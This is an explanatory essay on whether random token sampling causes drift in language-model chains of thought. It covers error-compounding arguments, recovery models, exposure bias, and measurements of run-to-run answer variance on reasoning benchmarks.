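# Does random token-by-token generation make language-model reasoning drift, and does outside structure fix it?

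## How does a language model write a chain of reasoning, and where does chance come in?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of it. To write, a program picks one piece according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. This loop produces all of the system's output, including the pages of working it writes before answering a hard question in mathematics or programming. Some researchers see this as a basic weakness. They argue that if chance affects every word, a long piece of reasoning should drift, and something outside the model will have to correct it. To judge that argument, we need to know exactly what is random in the loop and how the text already written affects the steps that follow.

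### Tokens, probabilities and temperature

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English, most tokens correspond roughly to a word. In other languages they tend to be smaller. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) counts 27 tokens in a German title of twelve words. The model chooses tokens one at a time, so a page of reasoning takes several hundred choices.

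Autoregressive generation means producing text one token at a time, each conditioned on all the text before it. In symbols, the probability of a whole text of n tokens is a product of n factors:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

This formula is exact. Any probability distribution over sequences factorises in this way, so the formula alone does not imply that a model reasons well or badly. How well it reasons depends on how good the individual factors are.

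The network arrives at each factor by giving every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit. A function named softmax then turns the scores z into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, and a higher temperature makes the choice of token more random. If a vocabulary has only three tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials at temperature 1 are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At temperature 0.5, the scores double to 4, 2 and 0 before the exponential, which raises the top token's probability to 0.87.

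| Token | Score | Probability at T = 0.5 | At T = 1 | At T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| B | 1 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| C | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

(Rounding makes two of the columns add up to 1.01.) Temperature changes how often the second and third choices come up, but it cannot change the order of the tokens, which is the same in every column. If the network gives its highest score to a wrong token, lowering the temperature makes that token more likely.

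As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. Greedy decoding is this limiting case. It always picks the most probable next token, so the same prompt gives the same text every time. Greedy decoding doesn't always find the most probable text, however. As *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, it maximises only the probability of the next token. Suppose a text can open with A (probability 0.6) or B (0.4), and the most likely next token has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding picks A and produces a pair with probability 0.30, while the best pair that opens with B has probability 0.36.

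Developers seldom use pure greedy decoding because, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, it produces generic and often repetitive text. Sampling from the full distribution can produce strange sentences, because the vocabulary contains many odd tokens that are each improbable but together come up often enough to matter. Lowering the temperature makes these tokens less likely but doesn't rule them out. Two common methods exclude the least probable tokens entirely. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold such as 0.9.

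Chance enters the loop only at the draw. The calculation before it is fixed, at least in principle, so the same text yields the same probabilities. But the draw happens at every step, and small chances of departing from the most likely token accumulate. If the top token had a probability of 0.99 at each of 1,000 steps, a sampled run (one complete generation from a given prompt) would match the greedy text word for word about once in 23,000 tries. Two runs will therefore almost always differ in wording, but they may still reach the same answer, since many wordings lead to the same result.

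### The text as working memory

A chain of thought, or chain, is the intermediate reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Researchers first obtained chains by prompting models with worked solutions or with just an instruction to think step by step. In *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, a survey of more than 300 papers, Anand, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) report that such prompting often improves performance on arithmetic, symbolic manipulation and logical deduction. They add that the model still writes the chain by probabilistic next-token generation, and that the steps may contain inconsistencies or justifications made up after the fact.

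Reasoning models write long chains without such prompting because their developers train them to, usually by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model writes a solution, a program tests the result, and the training procedure adjusts the network's parameters to make rewarded solutions more likely. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert attributes a large improvement in performance from the end of 2024 onwards to these models and to spending more computation on each answer. The training changes the token probabilities a great deal, but the model still generates its answer one token at a time.

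Why should writing things down help a neural network at all? Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, offer an account built on an analogy. A person sits in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds the person's memory resets to what it was on entering the room, and in each interval there is time to read the board and add a single word. The only way to solve anything long is to leave intermediate results on the board for the next interval. In the analogy the person is the network, each interval is one pass through it, and the words on the board are the tokens. Written out, with Sₖ for the text after k steps, M for the network together with the choice of token, and ⊕ for "append":

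Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

A single pass can do only a limited amount of computation, but the model can work through problems that no single pass could handle by writing a result into the text and building on it in the next pass. Apart from a cache of the network's earlier internal values, only the text persists from one pass to the next. The cache just saves time, because the network could recompute everything in it from the tokens. To account for the random draw, Levy and colleagues treat the random seed as one more input to M, which makes the whole process a deterministic function of text and seed.

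People worry about drift because each token the program draws becomes part of the state from which every later step starts. An unlucky word therefore changes the input to all the computation that follows. A correct intermediate result persists in the same way.

*DLaR* (2026) goes further and argues that the draw destroys information, because each step must commit to a single token and discard the rest of the distribution. (The paper's own method is a form of latent reasoning, in which a model carries vectors of numbers from step to step instead of words.) Taken literally, the claim about lost information is a little too strong for ordinary models. At each step, the network recomputes its internal values at every earlier position or fetches them from the cache, and the discarded alternatives were computed from those values. The choice of token does fix the text that later steps have to continue.

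A chain of thought can be compared to a list of the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each entry depends on all the earlier ones. A program that has written 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 needs those entries to calculate 42, but the list does not show how it calculated any of them. Levy and colleagues use this comparison to conclude that a chain of thought may help the model continue a computation without describing it, and that the words' role in the computation may not match their meaning to a reader. This is a reason to measure drift by what happens to the answer, and to be careful with judgements based on how the prose reads.

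### Drift, and two senses of convergence

Drift is the movement of a chain away from a correct solution, even though its text may stay fluent. *StaRPO* (2026) defines this more precisely with two sets of tokens at each step. The larger set holds every token to which the model gives a non-negligible probability, and the smaller set holds those that also respect the logic of the task. A token that is only in the larger set reads well but may turn the chain towards a wrong result. *Answer Engineering* (2026) describes the symptoms in long chains: the text omits a constraint, loses a detail of the case, or gives a variable a new meaning. These descriptions don't establish what causes drift, and a greedy chain, which involves no random draws, can drift too.

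Convergence can mean either that a chain settles on an answer and stops or that separate runs reach the same answer, and the two are easy to confuse. An invented example shows how each can fail. Pens cost £2 for three, and a customer buys twelve with a £10 note. How much change is due?

One run begins with "Twelve" and continues: twelve pens make four sets of three, four sets cost £8, the change is £2. A second run of the same model begins with "Each" and continues: each pen costs 67p, twelve pens cost £8.04, the change is £1.96. Both chains settle on an answer and stop, so both converge within the chain, but they do not converge across runs because their answers differ. The mistake in the second run was rounding the price to 67p, not beginning with "Each". A chain that began with "Each" and kept the price as two thirds of a pound would also have reached £2.

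In a third run, the model correctly calculates £8 and £2, then writes a question about whether the offer covers all twelve pens. It goes back to the four sets, gets £8 and £2 again, and repeats this cycle until it reaches the length limit. The customer never receives the right answer, although it appears many times in the text.

Real models can get stuck in loops. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), Pipis, Garg and colleagues gave a small reasoning model a contest problem about sorting twelve letters into six two-letter words. Under greedy decoding, the model counted the possible pairings correctly, then repeatedly derived that each word is a sorted pair, and finally repeated one statement endlessly.

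Less dramatically, a model can also settle on an answer before it stops writing. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) tracks the predicted answer through a chain and finds that it systematically reaches its final value before the explanation ends. Convergence in either sense doesn't prove that the answer is correct, since ten runs can agree on £1.96 and all be wrong.

### The thesis and its three claims

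In its strongest form, the thesis is that a model writes its reasoning by repeated random draws, each with some chance of leaving the set of continuations that lead to a correct answer. The text is the model's only lasting memory, so a bad draw becomes a premise for everything after it, and nothing within the process reliably corrects the error. On this view, a long enough chain is almost certain to fail unless something separate from it, such as a plan, a reset or a check, keeps it on course.

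Several authors each defend part of this thesis. Yann LeCun argues that the chance of a fully correct text shrinks exponentially with its length, an argument Miranda (2026) sets out in one line in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*. Liao (2026), in *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*, comes closest to the whole thesis, arguing that even on tasks without branching, reasoning breaks down beyond a critical length unless something divides the chain into segments. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, focus more on truth than on length. They argue that a model produces plausible text from a "stochastic core" and cannot tell true from false, so its users must provide that judgement, for instance through human oversight or verification modules. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced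 Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models on puzzles with explicit rules and concludes that robust reasoning "likely requires explicit structure beyond pure generation". *PILOT* (2026) takes a milder approach and tries to stabilise chains by adding guiding vectors, tailored to each problem, to the network's internal values.

These authors do not all mean the same thing by randomness. The noise in Liao's model includes sampling variance, but also approximation errors and the decay of information inside the network. Floridi and colleagues count even greedy decoding as "effectively" stochastic because training starts from random weights and stores statistical correlations. Under a definition this broad, no setting could remove the randomness, and no experiment could show whether it does harm. The thesis becomes testable if randomness means only the random choice of each token. It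 then divides into three claims, any of which a reader can accept without the others.

If the random draw of each token causes the drift, the same model should drift less on the same problems at a lower temperature. The rival explanation is that the model's probabilities are wrong before any token is drawn. In statistical terms, the first explanation attributes drift to variance, the part of a model's error that changes from run to run, and the second attributes it to bias, the part that is the same on every run. Removing the random draw removes the variance but leaves the bias unchanged.

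The claim that errors must accumulate with length neither depends on randomness nor follows from it. A greedy chain can also build on its own mistakes. A sampled chain might be at risk in only two or three places, or it might go wrong often and recover just as often. Everyone agrees that errors can accumulate, but whether they have to depends on the chain's ability to repair itself.

The last claim is that the remedy must come from outside the model. Outside structure is anything added to the model's own generation to steer or check it, including prompts, plans, resets, voting among several runs, search, and verifiers. A verifier is anything that judges a step or an answer, such as a second model or a proof checker. A remedy might instead come from inside the model, through training that improves the probabilities or through self-correction, in which the model finds and repairs its own mistake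 without outside information. A reasoning model that rechecks its arithmetic because training made such checks probable is using an inside remedy, even though the text looks the same as if a user had asked for the check. PILOT's vectors act within the network, but they count as outside structure because they are added to the model's own generation. Someone could accept that random draws cause drift and that errors accumulate with length, yet reject this last claim, if training alone can make the errors rare enough or the repairs frequent enough.

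## Must errors pile up as a chain gets longer?

The best-known argument for answering yes takes up a single slide. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, drew a tree of all possible token sequences and a much smaller tree of correct answers inside it. Each new token has some probability e of taking the text out of the smaller tree. A text that has left cannot get back in, so an answer of n tokens is correct only if it stays inside n times in a row:

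P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

LeCun concluded that autoregressive models are "doomed" and that only "a major redesign" could fix the problem.

At e = 1%, the probability of a correct answer falls to 37% after 100 tokens. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Shvets and Bei, 2025) uses this figure to illustrate the argument before disputing it. The probability halves about every 69 tokens and is 0.004% after 1,000. Reasoning models can write chains of 10,000 tokens or more. An even chance of a correct answer after 10,000 tokens would require an e of about 0.007%.

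### What the formula assumes

The algebra is right, so any dispute must be about the assumptions. Miranda lists three: the error probability is the same at every position, errors are independent of one another, and the model never recovers from an error. LeCun himself calls independence "a very strong assumption" in an interview excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*. The news site PPC Land quotes a version of the slide from a New York University seminar that includes the words "assuming independence of errors".

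Independence matters less than one might expect. Let eₜ be the probability of an error at step t, given that all earlier steps were correct. Then, whether or not errors are independent,

P(no error in n steps) = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) ⋯ (1 − eₙ)

If eₜ never drops below some fixed level above zero, this product still shrinks exponentially. If eₜ falls fast enough, the product levels off above zero. For example, with eₜ = 0.01/t², the risk of an error is 1% at the first step and falls at each later step, so the chance of an error-free chain stays above 98% at any length. A chain might behave a little like this if its hard choices come early and the rest is routine.

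Differences between problems have a similar effect. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of going wrong at each step on one problem in ten, and never goes wrong on the rest. Its average error rate at the first step is 1%, as in the example above, but 90% of its 1,000-step chains contain no error.

Whether an error is final depends on what counts as correct. If every line has to be right, the chain that rounded the price of a pen to 67p has already failed. If only the final answer has to be right, the model could still go back to two thirds of a pound and reach £2, so the text has not left the smaller tree. By that second standard, e should count only mistakes that no continuation could correct, and a written chain of thought contains hardly any of those. The outcome then depends on how likely the model is to write the correction.

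### LeCun's redesign

In the interview, LeCun proposes an energy-based model as an alternative. This network takes a prompt and a candidate answer and returns one number, the energy, which is near zero for a good answer and large for a bad one. To answer a question, the system searches for a low-energy candidate among abstract representations of answers rather than strings of words. A simple autoregressive decoder then turns the result into text. Because the system evaluates each candidate as a whole, it doesn't have to commit to the first word before working out the rest of the answer.

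Miranda (2026), in the draft post *Why Energy-Based Models?*, compares the computation needed to get probabilities from autoregressive and energy-based models. For each token, the softmax in an autoregressive model adds up terms over the vocabulary only, whereas an energy function over whole texts requires adding up a term for every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a 100-token text, the autoregressive model needs 5 million terms and the energy-based model about 10⁴⁷⁰. LeCun's search avoids this sum because comparing two candidates takes only their energies. Maximum likelihood, the standard training method, does need the sum, which is one reason researchers have looked for other ways to train energy-based models.

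Scoring whole answers avoids having to commit to each step, but the scores can still be wrong. If the network gives a bad answer low energy, a thorough search will find that answer. Miranda's example of an energy function without this defect is the core of the proof-checking program Lean, which in effect gives valid proofs zero energy and invalid ones infinite energy. Nothing comparable exists for most questions. Miranda also recommends treating the (1 − e)ⁿ formula as "a motivation, not a theorem", since the case for energy-based models does not depend on it.

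### How small gains in accuracy lengthen tasks

Even if we accept all three assumptions, the formula has a more hopeful side. Write p = 1 − e for the accuracy of a single step, and ask how many steps H a model can take before its chance of success drops to some level s. This is the horizon at success rate s. Setting pᴴ = s and taking logarithms gives

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 80% success |
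|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 2 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps |

For small e, the horizon is roughly −ln(s)/e, so dividing the error rate by ten multiplies the horizon by ten. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% does this, but would add less than one percentage point to the score on a test of single steps. Even with 99.9% accuracy per step, a model can take only 10 steps if it has to succeed 99% of the time.

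People have drawn opposite conclusions from this relation. A commenter quoted in *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes halving the error rate as "a truly outstanding feat" that "merely doubles" the length of coherent text. In the draft post on energy-based models, Miranda suggests that the leading laboratories have halved it repeatedly, through more and better data, more computation and further training, until the horizon exceeded what users need. The evidence is circumstantial. In 2022 people had to supervise nearly every step, and by 2026 long runs of unsupervised steps were routine. But models could also have managed longer tasks by getting better at repairing their errors, which the formula doesn't account for.

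### Recovery changes the curve

Suppose that a chain is always either on track or off track. At each step, a chain that is on track leaves it with probability e, and a chain that is off track returns with probability r. If xₜ is the chance of being on track after t steps, then

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − e)xₜ + r(1 − xₜ)

The chance stops changing when as much probability flows out as flows in, so that ex = r(1 − x), which gives x = r/(e + r). For a chain that starts on track, the full solution is

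xₜ = r/(e + r) + [e/(e + r)](1 − e − r)ᵗ

With r = 0, this reduces to LeCun's formula. With any positive r, the curve flattens out above zero.

| Chance of being on track, with e = 0.01 | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| r = 0.01 | 91% | 57% | 50% |
| r = 0.1 | 94% | 91% | 91% |

The three cases look almost the same after ten steps but differ widely after a thousand. The final level depends only on the ratio of the recovery rate r to the error rate e, so doubling r has the same effect as halving e. Either change raises the final level from 91% to 95%.

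Some mistakes can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a file or submitting a wrong answer. Suppose one error in a hundred is permanent and the model recovers from the others at r = 0.1. The chance of success then eventually decays exponentially, but it halves about every 7,600 steps instead of every 69. Errors may therefore make failure almost certain in the long run without doing so in any task of practical length. This calculation also assumes that r is constant. If a mistake becomes harder to undo as more text builds on it, r will fall as the chain gets longer, and so will the plateau.

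A commenter on the LessWrong post treats any recovery as enough to refute LeCun. In an "inner monologue", a model can estimate a wrong answer and then revise it, so the probability of error rises and then falls, which the formula does not allow. This refutes the strict claim that no error is recoverable, but it doesn't show whether r is 0.1 or 0.0001.

Miranda proposes to settle the question by measuring how often a system succeeds at different lengths and seeing which of three curves fits best: the geometric curve (1 − e)ⁿ, the two-state curve, or a flat line, which would mean success doesn't depend on length. The test would use models paired with a strict verifier such as Lean, which can reject a bad step so that the model goes back and tries again. If the two-state curve fits best, Miranda argues, researchers should stop comparing autoregressive models with energy-based ones and instead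 compare autoregressive models with and without a verifier.

This is a good test of whether errors have to accumulate in a complete system. But if the result is positive, the recovery might come entirely from the verifier, in which case the claim that the remedy must come from outside would still stand. A plateau can also occur without recovery. In the earlier example of a model that struggles with one problem in ten, no chain ever recovers from an error, and the success rate after t steps is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9ᵗ. The two-state curve with e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, which does include recovery, is about 0.91 + 0.09 × 0.89ᵗ. No ordinary experiment would separate those two curves. Showing recovery therefore requires looking at the steps inside the chains, or inserting an error and seeing what happens next.

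### Do only a few tokens matter?

Arbuzov and colleagues drop the assumption that the error rate is the same everywhere. They argue that only 5 to 10% of tokens are "key tokens", at which a model makes a decision that affects the whole answer, and that grammar and the nearby text more or less determine the rest. With k key tokens among n, and separate error rates for the two groups, their formula is

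P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, 50 of which are key tokens. If the error rate is 1% at the key tokens and 0.001% elsewhere, the chance that the whole text is correct is 60%. If the error rate is 1% at every token, the chance is 0.004%.

How reliability changes with length depends on how k grows. Arbuzov and colleagues distinguish three cases, all assuming that e_non is negligible. If k grows like the logarithm of n, reliability falls as a power of the length. If k grows like the square root of n, reliability falls as a stretched exponential, which is faster than a power but slower than LeCun's curve. If k has an upper limit, reliability levels off.

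They assume this slow growth without measuring it. If k were instead a fixed 5% of n, the formula would again give exponential decay, only twenty times slower. The second factor is also a problem, because even a tiny constant e_non eventually brings the product down to zero. The figure of about 9% that they cite in support comes from work by Fang and colleagues on which tokens a model predicts better when it can see distant context. That measure can include tokens that don't decide the answer and miss an arithmetic slip that does, since the slip may depend only on the line above. Still, the central idea is plausible. Most tokens in a solution could be different without affecting the result, so an error rate per token is probably the wrong measure. An error rate per real decision would be better, and a long-winded chain does not necessarily contain more decisions than a short one.

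### Liao's Theorem A

Liao also reaches a pessimistic conclusion, but without assuming a fixed error rate per token. The argument concerns how much information the state of the process contains about the right answer.

Let G be the answer to a yes-or-no question that the chain has to get right, with both answers equally likely at the start, and let Zₜ be the state after t steps. In the version that Liao proves, the decision advantage is ρₜ = 1 − 2Pₑ(t), where Pₑ(t) is the error rate of the best possible guess at G from Zₜ alone. The advantage is 1 when Zₜ determines G and 0 when the best guess is no better than a coin toss.

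The state has one probability distribution if the answer is yes and another if it is no. The total variation distance Δₜ between them is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The best guess is wrong with probability (1 − Δₜ)/2, so the decision advantage is Δₜ.

Liao then assumes that each step is a random transition K that depends only on the current state, and that it brings any two distributions μ and ν closer together by at least a fixed factor η, which is less than 1:

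TV(μK, νK) ≤ η × TV(μ, ν)

Mathematicians call this contraction. Applying it t times gives Δₜ ≤ ηᵗΔ₀, and with γ = −ln η this becomes

ρₜ ≤ ρ₀e^(−γt)

The bound sinks to a chosen threshold of reliability τ at the critical length

L* = (1/γ) ln(ρ₀/τ)

If η is 0.95, the starting advantage is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.1, then L* is about 31 steps. Because of this limit, Liao calls for shorter segments with some kind of stabilising operation between them.

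Each step of the proof is valid, but the decay comes entirely from the assumption of contraction, which Liao writes is "not derived here". The theorem therefore applies to language models only if they contract. In an appendix, Liao suggests estimating η from experiments and illustrates the decay with a few lines of code that start at 0.5 and repeatedly multiply by 0.95, noting that this is not a claim about language models.

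In an ordinary chain of thought, each step only adds to the text. If the state is the whole text so far, deleting the last token of Zₜ₊₁ recovers Zₜ. Any feature of the text that distinguished the two distributions before the step therefore distinguishes them just as well afterwards. The distance between them cannot shrink, so η is 1, γ is 0 and there is no critical length.

The network computes its next state from the earlier text, or the cache computed from it, as well as from its latest internal values. Liao might reply that Zₜ stands for the network's internal state, which has limited precision. If that state includes the text or cache, no information is lost. If it includes only the latest values, the next state depends on more than Zₜ, so the transition K that the proof needs does not exist.

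Even if contraction did occur, it would not imply failure. The two-state model with e = 0.01 and r = 0.1 is a contracting process, with η = 0.89. Chains that start on track and chains that start off track become harder to tell apart at every step, and with a threshold of 0.1 the critical length is 20 steps. This happens because both kinds end up on track 91% of the time. As the starting point loses its influence, so do early mistakes. That loss does harm when the chain has to carry a particular fact to the end, such as a condition in the question.

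Liao's proposed fix, stabilising nodes that compress the history into a summary, is also hard to reconcile with the theorem. By the measure used in the proof, a summary computed from the state can never contain more information about G than the state did, so it cannot restore a lost advantage. A reset can restore it by bringing in new information, such as the result of an outside check, or by returning to the original question. If the original question is still available, however, the information was never lost. Liao's experiments with resets may show a practical benefit, but the theorem does not explain it.

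The argument still partly applies to text that the model can no longer see or does not use well. Every model can take in only a limited length of text, and programs that run long tasks often drop or summarise the oldest part. This loses information, but not at a steady rate per token. A fact on the first page stays intact until that page is dropped, then disappears all at once. A model can save the fact by copying it forward, but each copy may introduce an error. If each copy is right 99% of the time, the fact has about a 90% chance of surviving ten copies in a row. This is exponential decay of the kind Liao has in mind, but it depends on the number of copies, which may be much smaller than the number of tokens.

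A model may also neglect text that it can still see. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a finding by Liu and colleagues that models make less use of the middle of a long input than of its beginning and end. This hurts the model but would not hurt the best possible guesser, who reads everything. A mathematical question usually determines its own answer, so the best possible guesser has an advantage of 1 before the chain begins, and the chain adds nothing to it. The chain still helps the model, because it turns information that the network could not use into a form that it can. Theorem A has no term for usable information, and training can improve a network's ability to use its text.

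Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, also derives exponential decay, but one step does not follow as printed. Majumdar assumes that the error rate at each step is at most ε and concludes that the chance of failure over L steps is at least 1 − e^(−εL). A model that never made an error would satisfy that assumption and never fail. The conclusion requires an error rate of at least ε, which is the point in dispute. A more useful part of the same proposition sets an upper limit on reliability that depends on the total drift over all steps. Majumdar notes that, with a suitable measure of distance, a paraphrase adds no drift. If the total drift stays finite as the text grows, the limit does not fall to zero.

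### What imitation learning predicts

An older and better-founded reason to worry about long chains is a mismatch between training and generation that researchers call exposure bias. A language model first learns by predicting the next token of texts that people wrote. When it generates, it has to continue its own text, and its mistakes may take it into situations that the training texts never covered. The LessWrong post gives an example from chess, where a model writes that a queen has been captured when it hasn't, a mistake not found in chess books, and then has to continue from there.

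It is an instance of a general problem in imitation learning, in which a learner watches an expert and tries to do the same. Let ε be the average error per step when the learner is in situations that the expert would have reached, and T the number of steps. If each error costs only the step on which it occurs, the total cost is about Tε. In the worst case, the first error ruins every step that follows. An error at step t then costs T − t further steps, and adding this up over all t gives about half of T²ε. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, apply these limits to text generation:

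Tε ≤ total excess error ≤ T²ε

Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that the quadratic growth can occur even in a setting with only three states. The learner's ability to recover determines which end of the range applies. If each error takes about 1/r steps to recover from, the total number of off-track steps grows in proportion to T.

These quantities count errors, whereas LeCun's formula gives the chance of having none. Quadratic growth in the number of bad steps is serious in a long essay, but when a problem has one final answer, failure is equally bad however many steps went wrong.

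*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows how much that distinction matters. It studies a learner trained on a fixed set of demonstrations, using the same loss function that developers use for language models, and examines how the gap between the learner's score and the expert's changes with the length of the task. The results below are for an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation.

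| How the shortfall grows with length | One set of parameters for all steps | A separate rule for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total score has a fixed maximum | No growth | Linear |
| Every step adds to the score | Linear | Quadratic |

A language model uses the same network at every position, so the first column applies. If only the final answer is scored, a chain of thought falls in the top row, where length by itself does no harm, because the model also learns more from a longer demonstration. The training method limits the error over a whole sequence, and for a given number of demonstrations that limit does not depend on their length, so the error per step must be smaller when the sequences are longer. LeCun's formula assumes that the error per step, e, stays fixed as the length n grows, but here e shrinks.

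Foster and colleagues also consider experts who, like human authors, do not always do the same thing in the same situation. They find that the number of demonstrations needed still does not depend on length when the total score has a fixed maximum. When every step counts toward the score, the number can grow with the square of the length. It grows only linearly if no single deviation lowers the score much once the expert takes over again, a condition they call recoverability. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow with length. The result for language generation was largely the same, though less clear-cut.

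These results hold only if the learner can, in principle, match the expert exactly and trains on demonstrations as long as the task. They give no guarantee for a model that learned from short solutions and then has to write a very long one. The theory shows that errors don't have to pile up, but it cannot show that any particular model avoids this.

Arora and colleagues found that errors did pile up in GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They gave it the first 50 tokens of 20,000 Wikipedia passages and let it continue each one to as many as 512 tokens. They measured its errors against a version of GPT-2 trained further on such passages, and the total error grew almost quadratically with length. The usual measure of a language model's quality, its average accuracy in predicting human text, barely reflected the problem because it doesn't test a model on its own writing.

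Arora and colleagues found that errors accumulated more under greedy decoding, which uses no randomness, than under random sampling. This makes it harder to blame the random draw for the accumulation. Greedy decoding produced 61% more error than there would have been without accumulation, compared with 39% more for sampling at temperature 1 and 25% more at temperature 1.2. They suspect that some randomness keeps the model from falling into the repetitive text that greedy decoding favours. GPT-2 was writing encyclopaedia prose, with no answer to get right, so the percentages may not carry over to reasoning.

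Another argument in the LessWrong discussion is that generated text must drift away from human text, because any small difference between the two distributions compounds over many tokens and makes a long generated passage exponentially less probable than a typical human one. The post's author replies that the same would be true of almost any two writers, and that an essay is not wrong just because someone else would have been unlikely to write it. The argument also fails at low temperature, where a model can produce text that is duller but more probable than typical human writing.

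The classical remedy for exposure bias is to let the learner act and have an expert show what to do in the situations the learner reaches. The commenter quoted in the post thought this was hopeless for language models because people would have to write corrections for more text than the internet contains. The reinforcement learning behind reasoning models avoids much of that difficulty. The model trains on its own chains, including their mistakes, and a chain that goes wrong and then recovers receives the same reward as one that was right throughout. The bounds for pure imitation do not cover a model trained this way.

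## How much do answers change from one run to the next?

Researchers have to measure how much of a model's error comes from chance, because it can't be worked out from theory alone. They give the model the same questions many times and compare its answers.

Suppose two models each average 60% on a test of 100 questions. Model A answers the same 60 questions correctly on every run and gives the same wrong answers to the other 40. Model B has a 60% chance of getting each question right on any run. All of A's errors are bias, so running it again changes nothing. B's errors vary from run to run, and in two runs we should expect one to be right and the other wrong on about 48 of the 100 questions.

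B's total scores make it look far more consistent than it is. Good luck on some questions cancels bad luck on others, so about two thirds of its runs score between 55 and 65.

### Right once or right every time

One common measure, Pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. With 16 attempts, A scores 60% and B almost 100%. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, propose a stricter measure called G-Pass@k, which in its basic form is the chance that all k attempts are correct. If a model answers a question correctly in c of n runs, the estimate for that question is

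G-Pass@k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The score for a test is the average over its questions. With 48 runs and k = 16, a question that the model misses only once scores two thirds, because the bad run has a one in three chance of being among the 16 chosen. A looser version asks for only a certain share of the k attempts to be correct.

The table gives some of their results on LiveMathBench, a set of competition and examination problems. The last column gives the calculated result for a model that, like B, has the same chance of success on every question.

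| Model | Greedy decoding | At least 8 of 16 right | All 16 right | All 16 right if the model were like B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 81.1% | 83.6% | 69.5% | 3.5% |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 74.1% | 76.3% | 48.3% | 0.8% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 72.7% | 74.9% | 40.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o | 44.8% | 41.9% | 22.2% | under 0.1% |

(The first figure for o1-mini is an average of 20 sampled runs, because OpenAI does not let users set its temperature.)

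Liu and colleagues emphasise how far scores fall when all 16 attempts have to be right, but the drop is much smaller than it would be for a model like B. DeepSeek R1 was closer to model A, since it solved most of the questions it could solve at all on every attempt. Models were less consistent on harder problems. On a set from a 2024 mathematics competition, QwQ's score fell from 44% to 8%. These models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

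### Luck on small tests

Many comparisons of reasoning models rely on competitions with only 30 or 40 questions. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models with 20 random seeds each. A seed is the number that starts a program's sequence of random draws. Accuracy varied by up to 15% on the 30-question AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and by up to 13% on a 40-question competition. One extra correct answer on AIME adds more than three percentage points, so a lucky run can easily change which of two similar models scores higher.

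A model like B, with a 30% chance of solving each of 30 questions, would vary even more. Its best and worst scores over 20 runs would typically differ by about 30 points. The smaller observed spread suggests that models always solve some questions and never solve others.

Averaging several runs helps, but not always enough. Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) warns that even two sets of five runs may give different impressions of the same model. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), a later paper about a training method, reports eight-run averages for a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. On a 2025 competition, the averages with three different seeds were 20.4%, 21.7% and 27.1%. Over four competitions together, they ranged only from 34.0% to 35.3%. A claimed five-point improvement may therefore be luck if it comes from one short test, but it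 is much harder to dismiss if it holds over several tests and many runs.

### ReasonBENCH

*ReasonBENCH* (Potamitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) examines run-to-run variation across a wider range of tasks. The 2026 revision tests 12 models and 10 reasoning strategies, generally with 30 runs of each combination. The strategies range from asking for an answer directly to searching a tree of partial solutions, and all ten use the same small model, GPT-4.1 Nano. The six tasks cover arithmetic puzzles, programming, science problems, questions that require several documents, expert-level examination questions and sonnets.

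On the document questions, the best strategy beat its nearest competitor in 77% of paired runs, and the best model beat its nearest competitor in 88%. A researcher who ran each strategy once would have had a 23% chance of seeing a tie or the wrong winner.

Potatmitis and colleagues also divide the variance in scores on individual questions among its possible sources, once for the strategies and once for the models.

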